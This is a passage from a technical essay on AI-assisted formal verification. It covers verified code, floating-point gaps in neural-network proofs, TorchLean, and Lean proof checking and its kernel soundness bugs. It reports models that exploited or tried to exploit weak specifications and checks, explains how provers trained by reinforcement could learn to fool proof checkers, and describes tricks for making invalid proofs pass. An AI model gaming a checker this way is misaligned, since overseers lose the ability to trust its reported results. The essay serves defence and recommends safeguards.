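To test the system on known flaws, the researchers put two old bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough.

DeepMind claims that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol by any method, although parts of it had been verified. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of Signal's newer post-quantum code, which run automatically whenever an engineer changes that code. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that earlier verification work at Signal helped them work faster, so a team starting with an unfamiliar codebase will probably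 need longer.

### Time and human work

Smaller projects show a similar reduction in time. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The 39,000 lines of Lean took 27 working days with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The models repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies. Reasoning about function calls alone took him two days.

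*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert, a verified compiler for C, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original took six years. The agents had an easier task because they could follow a finished design and proof, but many organisations have older verified code they might want to move this way.

None of these projects had a second team do the work without AI, so the savings are estimates by people who know the work well. The savings are large enough that the general conclusion would hold even if the estimates were considerably wrong. If the estimate for IDS were ten times too high, for example, the experts would still need about a month to do what the system did in seven hours.

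Proofs have also become easier to keep up to date. A change to a program can break many proofs, which used to be a strong reason not to verify code that changes often. Ho and colleagues now leave most repairs to broken proofs to agents.

### What this means for learned systems

All these proofs are about code that language models write, not about the models. The SymCrypt proofs give no assurance about Claude's answers to ordinary questions or about the next program it writes, which needs its own proof.

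A language model could write the braking controller's shield and prove that it preserves the invariant. Current agents can probably do this easily, because the shield is a few lines long and its proof needs only ordinary algebra. But the network that commands the acceleration would remain unverified.

The same limit applies to the largest-score program. If a car's camera network gives "clear road" a score of 9 and "pedestrian" a score of 3, the verified program correctly returns the position of "clear road", even if somebody is crossing.

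The program might not choose the largest score when it runs with a real network. The Dafny proof covers whole numbers, but networks usually produce floating-point numbers, which include the error value NaN ("not a number"). If the first score is NaN, a floating-point version of the loop never replaces it, so the program returns position 0 whatever the other scores are. In the braking shield, by contrast, a failed comparison with NaN leads to braking, which is safe.

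## Verifying the software that trains and runs the network

A proof about the braking network applies to a mathematical function that turns speed and distance into an acceleration. The car, however, runs a file that an export tool produced from the training code. Other software prepares the network's inputs, a compiler rearranges its operations, and a processor rounds the results. If any of these steps changes the function, the proof remains valid but no longer describes what the car does.

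### How the file can differ from the network

Verifiers usually read a network from an exchange format such as ONNX, which stores it as a graph of operations. George and colleagues warn that some export tools run the program once and record only what happens in that run. Suppose a car's braking code uses one set of weights up to 15 m/s and another above it. If an engineer exports the code with a sample speed of 10 m/s, the file contains only the low-speed weights. The verifier then analyses those weights at every speed, even though the car uses the other set above 15 m/s. George and colleagues developed TorchLean to close this gap between the network that is verified and the one that runs.

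The order of the numbers matters too. If the network takes speed first but the car's software supplies distance first, then at 10 m/s with 7 m to go, the network receives a speed of 7 m/s and a distance of 10 m. Accelerating would be safe in that state, so a network with a valid proof may accelerate, even though the real car needs 7.51 m to accelerate safely and has only 7 m.

A similar mistake can occur inside the network. Layers often add a fixed number, the bias, to each label's score. Suppose there are two images and two labels, and the biases are 10 and 0. Each row below belongs to an image and each column to a label:

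```
scores      one bias per label      one bias per image
1   2            11   2                  11   12
3   4            13   4                   3    4
```

The middle version is right and picks the first label for both images. The last version wrongly picks the second label for both, but it causes no error message because there happen to be as many images as labels.

Compilers also replace formulas with equivalent ones. Many training programs calculate expressions such as ln(e^100 + e^0). The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10^38, while e^100 is about 2.7 × 10^43, so the direct calculation gives infinity. The equivalent formula 100 + ln(1 + e^−100) gives 100. The two formulas are equal over the real numbers, so a proof over real numbers applies equally to both.

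### Rounding

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits. Between about 67 million and 134 million, that leaves only the multiples of 8, and the order of a calculation can change its result:

```
(100000000 + 1) − 100000000 = 0
(100000000 − 100000000) + 1 = 1
```

In the first line, the processor rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000 before it subtracts.

Suppose a neuron computes this sum and the car brakes only if the result is at least 0.5. Over the real numbers the sum is 1, so a verifier can prove that the car brakes. A processor that adds the terms in the first order gets 0, so the car doesn't brake.

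Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The range then always contains the exact result, but it can miss the processor's result. A verifier that uses the second order never has to round, so its range contains only 1. A verifier that uses the first order places 100,000,001 between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008. Subtracting gives a range from 0 to 8, which contains both possible results, 0 and 1.

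Szász and colleagues proved that this holds more generally. Interval arithmetic covers the processor's result if it follows the processor's order of operations. If the processor may use any order, a verifier that uses the wrong one can miss a possible result. CROWN and zonotope methods have the same weakness because, for a plain sum, they reduce to a form of interval arithmetic. A simple rule such as adding the largest numbers first does not always find the lowest possible result either.

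In practice, the order of operations depends on the software library, the processor and even the number of inputs the computer handles at once. Szász and colleagues built networks that classify correctly with one precision or order and wrongly with another, and every verifier they tested missed some of them. They conclude that a verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the computer. A fixed order would help a great deal, but *TAO* (2025), a paper about checking neural-network calculations on different machines, notes that forcing machines to give identical results makes them slower. It also mentions a tool, FPRev, that works out the order a given system uses.

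Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2020, when *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* described how to use numerical error to attack networks that verifiers had analysed. The paper recommended modelling floating-point arithmetic in both the verifier and the running software, or using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

Deliberately built networks show that a guarantee can fail, but not how often ordinary ones do. When a network combines numbers of similar size, the errors are usually tiny, and a builder can often bound them. Take the small network from the section on neural network verifiers:

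```
y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)
```

With inputs between −1 and 1, rounding can change each inner sum by at most 2^−24 and the final sum by at most 2^−23. ReLU never enlarges an error, so the total error is at most 2^−22, or about 0.00000024. Over the real numbers, y never exceeds 2, so y ≤ 2.5 also holds on the processor. The general remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property over the real numbers, with a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

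### Certigrad

Bugs in training software are hard to notice, because noisy data or a poorly designed model can produce the same symptoms. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017), Selsam, Liang and Dill proposed proving the training code correct instead of relying on tests. They describe their system, Certigrad, as the first application of machine-checked proof to the development of machine-learning systems. They wrote both the program and the proof in an early version of Lean.

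Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss (the network's error score) changes when the weights change. A small example from the paper concerns the function ln(1 + e^x). A programmer writes its gradient as 1/(1 + e^x). When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean is left with a goal that is false:

```
1/(1 + exp x) = exp x/(1 + exp x)
```

The right-hand side is the correct gradient, so the failed proof also shows how to fix the bug. A test at x = 0 would have missed it, because both sides equal one half there.

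Certigrad trains models that include random steps, so it estimates the gradient from random samples. Its main theorem is that these estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average over all random choices is the true gradient of the average loss. The theorem holds only under certain conditions, such as that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist and that the order of differentiation and integration can be exchanged. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that tries to prove these conditions for a particular model, and used it successfully on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. The main proof also exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse.

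They assumed the standard facts about gradients and integrals instead of proving them. This saves work, but one false assumption can make any statement provable. For example, the rule x/x = 1, without the condition that x is not zero, is enough to prove that 0 = 1. Their first draft left out some conditions on integrals. Adding them meant that the main theorem needed two more preconditions, but the program didn't have to change.

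The theorem is about real numbers, most of which computers can't store exactly. To run Certigrad, its developers replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers and used Eigen, an existing library, for matrix operations. They didn't prove that either substitution was correct. On images of handwritten digits, Certigrad took 7 percent longer than Google's TensorFlow for each pass through the training data, and the loss fell at the same rate. Checking the proof adds nothing to the running time, but most of that time is spent on matrix multiplication, which the unverified library performs. The comparison used a small model on two processor cores, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on the hardware that trains large models.

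### What TorchLean proves

In February 2026, George and colleagues released TorchLean, which lets users define a network in Lean with commands like those of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. TorchLean turns the definition into a graph in which each operation uses only earlier results. For y = ReLU(W·x + b), the graph multiplies x by W, adds b and applies ReLU. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, calculate gradients and prove bounds, and the graph's values can be real numbers, intervals or floating-point numbers. The size of every array is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible sizes. Users must also specify how to spread a bias over an array.

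George and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of programs that only calculate a network's output, translating a program into a graph preserves its results. They have not proved this for every program a user can write in TorchLean.

TorchLean describes 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in two ways. One description works on the individual bits, includes infinities and NaN, and can run inside Lean. The other calculates an exact real result and then rounds it, which makes it easier to prove how rounding errors build up through a computation graph. George and colleagues proved that the two agree on basic operations as long as no result is infinite or NaN. They did not prove that any real processor matches these descriptions, so a theorem about a deployed network has to assume that the processor does. Functions such as e^x and tanh are a further difficulty because the floating-point standard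 doesn't fix their results, so different libraries can return different values.

Backpropagation, the usual method of calculating gradients, works backwards from the output. TorchLean's theorem about gradients establishes that if the rule for each operation is correct, backpropagation correctly adds up all the contributions to each gradient, in any graph. For example, suppose v = 3·x and y = v² + v, with x = 2. The output y depends on v through both v² and v, which at v = 6 contribute 12 and 1 to the gradient. The gradient with respect to v is therefore 13, and the gradient with respect to x is 3·13 = 39. A program that kept only one of the contributions would return 36 or 3 instead of 39.

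George and colleagues proved the rules for many common operations, including matrix multiplication, convolution and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so its rule applies only to nonzero inputs. The proofs cover some forms of attention, but not a complete GPT-style model. Like Certigrad's, this theorem is about real numbers.

TorchLean can check certificates for bounds that other software produces. A certificate lists a range for every operation in the graph, and Lean recalculates each range from the ones before it. In the two-neuron network, Lean accepts a claim that x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2 but rejects a claim of −2 to 1.9, because it calculates an upper limit of 2.

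### TorchLean's case studies

The first test used 30 robustness properties of networks that recognise handwritten digits:

| Where the bounds came from | Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Interval arithmetic | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with α values from another solver | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External solver on an ordinary processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
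| External solver on a graphics processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The 13 proofs from the external solver count as TorchLean results only if Lean replays their certificates, so the best checked result in the table is 6 of 30. Even those six depend on more than Lean's kernel, because the checker used Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers for speed, and the kernel can't reason about their operations.

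A second study checked a linear classifier for 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified 318 of them against changes of up to 0.02 in each input. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. A linear classifier calculates only one weighted sum for each possible digit, so this tests the certificate checker but provides little evidence about deep networks.

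In the third study, of a controller with a Lyapunov function, George and colleagues compared two ways of running the stage that searches for counterexamples and refines the networks. Ordinary Python code took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean with its bit-level arithmetic took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. The results also differed, with a positive loss for nine of ten candidate states in Python and seven of ten in TorchLean. These figures cover only the search and don't show that the controller was proved stable. The timings suggest that exact simulation of floating-point arithmetic is useful for checking a small final result but far too slow for training.

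For a network that approximates the solution of a physical equation, TorchLean can also bound how far the network is from satisfying that equation. This requires bounds on the network's derivatives as well as its output.

### Compilers and GPU code

Large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which execute small programs called kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication. TorchLean can call kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, but it doesn't verify them. Each kernel corresponds to an operation defined exactly in Lean, and the user assumes that the two agree under stated conditions, such as a particular array layout and order of addition. Tests can support this assumption. George and colleagues mention verified kernels as a possible future step.

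How much a faulty GPU kernel matters depends on what the GPU is used for. If it only searches for a certificate, the fault can waste time but can't make Lean accept a false bound. If it runs the car's braking network, the same fault can change the command that reaches the brakes.

Fused kernels, which combine several operations for speed, show what a proof can and can't cover. In attention, each value's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. FlashAttention, a widely used fast method, computes the weighted average in blocks without storing all the weights. Suppose the scores are 1 and 3 and the corresponding values are 10 and 20. After the first block, the program has a total weight of 1 and a weighted sum of 10. When it meets the higher score, it multiplies both by e^(1−3), or about 0.135, and adds the new weight of 1 and the new value of 20:

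```
(0.135·10 + 20)/(0.135 + 1) ≈ 18.8
```

This block-by-block method gives the same average as ordinary attention, which calculates all the weights first, and TorchLean includes a theorem that the two are equal. It also has a theorem that a fused operator equals ordinary attention, but the outline that George and colleagues print defines the operator as ordinary attention, so the two are equal by definition. Neither theorem shows that a particular CUDA program carries out the method correctly. The program may also round differently from ordinary attention because it performs the operations in a different order.

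A verified compiler would remove some of these assumptions. One approach is to prove once that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program, as was done for the C compiler CompCert. Another is to have the compiler produce a proof for each program it translates, which is easier to maintain when the compiler changes often. TorchLean's translation theorem is an example of the first approach, but it avoids the hardest part, proving that aggressive optimisations are correct, because the translation isn't meant to make programs faster.

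The second approach also suits kernels that a language model writes. Suppose a model writes a matrix multiplication that works in blocks of 32 and skips any remainder. Tests with 64 and 128 inputs pass, but in a layer with 100 inputs the kernel ignores the last four. A specification that covers every size would expose the mistake. A proof would also have to show that the kernel's threads don't interfere with each other, for example by one reading a number before another has written it. That makes it harder than most of the proofs about ordinary code in the previous section.

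Until such proofs exist, a builder can check individual runs. The protocol in *TAO* accepts a result if each operation stays within a tolerance based on mathematical error bounds and measured errors. If two parties disagree, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation and checks it. These checks can catch a faulty kernel without requiring identical results from every machine, but they give no guarantee about inputs that nobody has run.

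### Correct gradients, low loss and good behaviour

Certigrad and TorchLean prove that training code calculates the right gradient, but training can still fail if the step size is too large. Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss is (w − 3)², so the best value is 3 and the gradient is 2·(w − 3). Each training step subtracts the gradient times the step size. The distance from 3 shrinks by a fifth at every step if the step size is 0.1, but grows by a fifth if it is 1.1.

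A low loss doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Suppose the braking network learns from 1,000 recorded states and matches the right command in 999 of them. In the other state, it accelerates at 2 m/s² when it should brake at 8 m/s². The squared error there is 100, but the average over all the states is only 0.1, so the loss is low even though the car can still hit the obstacle.

Researchers have given machine-checked proofs that learning or a related process converges, but mostly for systems much simpler than current networks. Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, wrote about 16,000 lines of Lean on two classic designs. A Hopfield network stores patterns of 1s and −1s and recovers them from damaged copies. To store the pattern 1, −1, 1, the Hebbian learning rule sets the weight between each pair of neurons to the product of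 their values in the pattern. If the network then starts from the damaged copy 1, 1, 1, the second neuron receives −1 from each of the others, so it changes to −1, which restores the pattern.

The proof that such a network settles down uses a quantity called its energy. Each change lowers the energy or, in a tie, leaves it the same and turns a neuron from −1 to 1. The network therefore never returns to a state it has left, and it has only finitely many states, so it eventually stops changing. While writing the proof, Cipollina and colleagues noticed that textbooks omit the condition that the order of updates must not neglect any neuron. In the example, if only the first and third neurons ever update, both stay at 1 and the network never recovers the pattern.

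Cipollina and colleagues proved that repeated updates of a Boltzmann machine, a random version of a Hopfield network, approach a single probability distribution whatever the starting state. Most of the probabilistic definitions use exact real numbers and can't run as programs. A continuous version of the Hopfield network has an update rule equivalent to attention in transformers, but the convergence proof is for neurons with two states, so it doesn't extend to transformers.

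TorchLean includes a convergence result for reinforcement learning. An agent can estimate how much future reward each state leads to by repeatedly updating its estimate for each state using its estimates for the states that follow. If it values a reward one step later at 99 percent of an immediate one, each round of exact updates reduces the largest error by at least 1 percent, so 459 rounds reduce it to less than a hundredth of its original size. The result doesn't cover networks that learn to approximate these values by gradient descent. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, TorchLean describes the probability distribution of the noisy images, but George and colleagues don't claim to prove that a trained model removes the noise well.

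Learning theory also has theorems about behaviour on new data, called generalisation bounds. According to George and colleagues, Bagnall and Stewart formalised bounds of this kind in 2019 in Rocq, then called Coq. If the examples are independent draws from the situations the system will meet, a standard bound is:

```
true error ≤ observed error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n))
```

Here n is the number of examples, N is the number of networks that training could have chosen, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For a finished network and 10,000 fresh test examples, N is 1, and with δ at 5 percent the extra term is 1.2 percentage points. For the 60,000 training examples, N is the number of possible settings of the weights. With 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the extra term is about 30 percentage points. With a million weights it exceeds 100, so the bound provides no information. More refined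 bounds exist, but they still limit only the average error.

A machine-checked proof can show that the formula is correct, but not that the examples resemble the roads where the car will drive. A verifier's proof about the braking network relies only on the network's final weights and a sound account of the arithmetic used to run it, not on the examples.

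## Checking the proof and what it rests on

Suppose an AI agent delivers the braking shield as a Lean project, with a proof that the car never crosses the line. Two blue tick marks beside the theorem mean that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the ticks are enough for everyday work, where the main danger is an honest mistake. But the guide classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as "malicious", along with code meant to deceive. Even without any intent to deceive, a system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a fault in the checker instead of a valid proof.

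The builder therefore also needs to read the theorem and its definitions, list the axioms, look for gaps, rebuild the project in isolation, check the proof with an independent kernel, and write down what is still trusted without proof.

### Reading the theorem and its definitions

The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one the builder wanted. It is safest for the builder to write the statement before the agent starts and to confirm afterwards that the agent proved exactly that statement. The agent may add any number of lemmas and definitions, and nobody has to read them unless the statement depends on them.

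The definitions the statement does use need careful reading. Lean defines division by zero as zero. Suppose the theorem is that d is still at least v²/(2b) after any command the shield accepts, with no requirement that b be positive. It then also covers a car with no brakes, for which b = 0. The formula gives that car a stopping distance of zero metres, so the theorem can be proved but doesn't establish whether the car can stop.

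A Lean project can also define its own notation, so an imported file could change what a theorem means without changing how it looks. Some external checkers can display the statement without that notation.

### Axioms and gaps

Like Isabelle, Lean has a placeholder called `sorry` for a missing proof. If the shield's proof uses a lemma from another file and that lemma contains `sorry`, the blue ticks still appear. The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps by listing everything that the theorem and its lemmas assume.

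A complete proof normally depends on at most three axioms. Roughly, propext treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, Classical.choice picks an example of something known to exist, and Quot.sound treats equivalent objects as equal. If sorryAx appears in the list of axioms, the proof has a gap. Any other name in the list is an extra assumption, such as an agent's claim that the network never accelerates near an obstacle.

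The axiom list also exposes a fault that the security company Trail of Bits reported in September. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a very short Lean file that appears to prove the theorem. To save time, a Lean proof can run a calculation as compiled code and use the answer without having the kernel work through it. For a function that extracts part of a string, the compiled code and the mathematical definition could give different answers. Using both answers in one proof produces a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

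The company found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method. The kernel was not at fault. The axiom list had an extra entry for the compiled calculation, so a builder who allows only the three standard axioms avoids the problem. Independent kernels can't check proofs of this kind because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the fault about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch five days after it.

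A deception can get past Lean's list of axioms. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2023), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted an example in which Lean accepted a proof of a false statement and listed no axioms. Another participant pointed out that someone could hide such a trick inside an impressive-looking automatic tactic, but that an external checker would detect it.

### Rebuilding the proof in isolation

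Building a Lean project runs code from that project, such as its tactics. This code can do anything the user's account allows, including changing the files where Lean stores finished proofs. If the agent's project did this on the builder's computer, no later check on that computer could be trusted.

A tool called lean4checker reads the stored proofs and passes them through the kernel again. This catches programs that added a theorem without having it checked, but the tool assumes that the stored files have a valid format. For high-risk cases, the Lean Language Reference recommends another tool, comparator, which works in four steps:

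1. The builder writes the theorem in a separate "challenge" file and lists the permitted axioms.
2. Comparator builds the agent's project in a sandbox, which limits what the project's code can reach.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the exported theorem matches the challenge and replays the proof through Lean's kernel, an independent kernel or both.

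The kernel that makes the decision therefore never runs in the same process as the agent's code. The first of two kernel faults fixed in July 2026 let a malicious program in the kernel's process make the kernel accept any theorem. Patrick Hulin found the fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), the notes for the release that fixed it, points out that such programs already had cruder ways to cheat and that the fault did not affect comparator.

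Faster tools often leave out the isolation. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for one of them, warns that a creative adversary could make an invalid proof appear valid, and recommends isolated tools for untrusted code. Rute (2025) sensibly proposed that a secure checker may reject a few valid proofs it can't handle but must never accept an invalid one. Comparator is designed to meet this standard, although according to its own description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, nobody has independently tested how well it withstands malicious input.

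### Running an independent kernel

Isolation doesn't help if the kernel accepts an invalid proof that arrives as plain data, as it did in the second July fault. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

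Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported the fault. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in a postmortem quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check when processing certain data type definitions. Lean's front end normally makes the check first, so only a program that sent such a definition straight to the kernel could exploit the fault. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the fault could be exploited even through comparator.

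The independent kernels had mixed results. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did make the missing check. Kumar's proof still passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated fault, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which had since been fixed. An up-to-date version would have rejected the proof. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its handling of these definitions was ported from there.

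Two kernels therefore provide less protection than multiplying their error rates would imply. If each accepted one invalid proof in a thousand and their faults were unrelated, only about one in a million would pass both, provided nobody chose the proof with the kernels in mind. But Kumar's proof combined both faults, and a prover that can test its attempts against both kernels can look for such combinations. It helps to keep both kernels up to date and to choose kernels that don't share code.

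Lean's developers run an online arena where anyone can submit a kernel and compare its results with those of other kernels. The tests include invalid proofs that some kernels have wrongly accepted. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes one that exploits the way the affected kernels store the results of earlier comparisons to save time. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota, an independent kernel, checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 36.8 minutes. It neither accepted nor rejected a proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which is inconvenient but much safer than accepting an invalid proof.

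### Provers that learn to exploit the checker

Reinforcement learning rewards a prover for any output the checker accepts. A weak specification lets the model cheat on one task, but a kernel fault could let it pass every task, including those with no valid solution. Suppose one in 10,000 attempts happens to exploit such a fault. A training run with 10,000 tasks and eight attempts at each would contain about eight of these attempts. Each would earn the full reward, making the model more likely to exploit the fault again.

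The models in Tan's experiments, in the SymCrypt project and in *The Prover Is the Judge* all exploited, or tried to exploit, gaps that their checks left open. These gaps were in the specification, the assumptions or the surrounding checks, and none was a fault in a kernel.

The evidence about kernels is more limited. Models helped people find both July faults, but neither case shows that training alone had taught a model to attack a kernel. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that his proof exploited a recently reported nanoda fault, although he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested that both faults came to light at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

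Someone training a prover can take precautions to stop it from earning rewards without valid proofs. The prover's code should run in a separate process from the checker, with no access to the files that record the reward. A second kernel can recheck accepted proofs, and if the two kernels disagree, training should stop until someone has explained why. The builder can also include some statements known to be false, because an accepted proof of one would immediately reveal a fault. If the checker accepts a proof of a true statement, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, the verdict alone doesn't show whether the proof is valid.

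### What remains trusted

Even after every check has passed, the program still depends on things the proof doesn't cover. Lean-zip is an example. Ten AI agents wrote this version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a test from April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation from the code and asked a Claude agent to attack it, without revealing that it was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it fails. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory faults in the verified code but two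 problems elsewhere.

The more serious problem was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program uses. A size calculation could overflow, causing the runtime to reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. This affected every version of Lean up to that time, and a fix was still pending when the blogger described the fault. The other problem was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved no theorems. That part used a size stated in the file without checking it, so a small malicious file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

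The results are encouraging for verification, but they don't test the main theorem very well. Fuzzers of this kind mainly detect crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system prevents many of these even in programs with no correctness proof. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would supply a file made some other way.

The braking shield has a similar trusted base:

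| What the builder trusts | What a fault could do | How to rely on it less |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem and its definitions | The proof is about the wrong property | Have experts review them, and try programs known to be unsafe |
| Lean's logic | Every statement becomes provable | Use the known results that relate it to set theory |
| The kernels, exporter, comparison tool and sandbox | They accept an invalid proof or the wrong theorem | Run several kernels and a second comparison tool |
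| The compiler | The car runs a different program from the verified one | Verify the machine code, or use a smaller translator |
| The runtime and operating system | The shield crashes or its memory is corrupted | Use as little of them as possible, and fuzz the rest |
| Unverified code, such as the code that reads sensor messages | The shield receives the wrong distance or none at all | Extend the proof to this code, or keep it simple and test it heavily |
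| The processor | A correct program gives a wrong result | Run the shield on two processors and brake if they disagree |

Lean's logic is probably the least worrying item. Logicians have shown that it is consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent when we also assume that infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets, exist. The July faults were mistakes in programs that implement the logic, not in the logic itself.

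Replacing one trusted component can introduce another, such as the processor description in the Signal proofs. SampCert is a library, verified in Lean, that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. Its code is translated by a purpose-built tool, so the builder has to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler. Amazon uses SampCert in its AWS Clean Rooms service.

The trusted base of a program verified in Dafny includes the SMT solver, and solvers can have bugs. *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in the solver cvc5. TBTL's team found the bug while testing its own verifier, then fixed it. The bug could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. A builder can run a second solver, but a solver that produces a certificate for a small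 checker to verify would offer stronger protection.

### Proofs too long to read

When a proof is short, a mathematician who reads it may notice an invalid step that a faulty kernel has accepted. This safeguard is lost when the proof has millions of lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Mathematicians already had Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof, so a fault in the checker would not have put the theorem in doubt.

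No earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been accepted. The hypothesis says that the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it, while the proof checker Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to check it.

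The first step of the procedure was unusually easy here because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier. Reviewers could compare Alpöge's theorem with that statement instead of relying on a definition that he or Claude had written.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certification. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several kernels to check an export of the proof, separate from any malicious code in the original files. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. This gives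 more assurance than testing alone, but the computer still has to run the checkers correctly.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a detailed record of his own checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all the files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted them, and the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda and con-leche also accepted the full export. Lean4lean accepted every file, although five needed a higher limit on computation. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that on 22 November the official kernel's replay of the full export and an end-to-end check were still running. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

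Sutherland's checks also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. They don't cover the broader conjectures about other L-functions, and the joint certification covers only the original hypothesis.

None of these people has confirmed that they understand the whole argument. Alpöge acknowledges that he hasn't mastered parts of it, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no one fully understands it yet. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The lack of understanding matters for mathematics, but it doesn't weaken the evidence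 that the theorem is true, because that evidence rests on checks by several kernels and a statement that people can read.

The translation of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry and related subjects, is harder to judge. The company Axiom Math says its AI agents have translated the work's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports the announcement but names no outside group that has confirmed the result. Kernels can check all the proofs, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, but somebody also has to compare thousands of definitions and theorems with the original text. A wrong definition may make later theorems impossible to prove, which would help expose the error. But if the agents then changed those theorems to fit the definition, the whole library could pass every kernel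 and still differ from the original.

Verified software usually lacks the kind of short, agreed statement that the Riemann hypothesis has. It is more like the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebraic geometry with many definitions and theorems to state correctly. For example, no existing library supplied a short, agreed statement of what Signal's code should do.

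## Judging how far the guarantee reaches into the world

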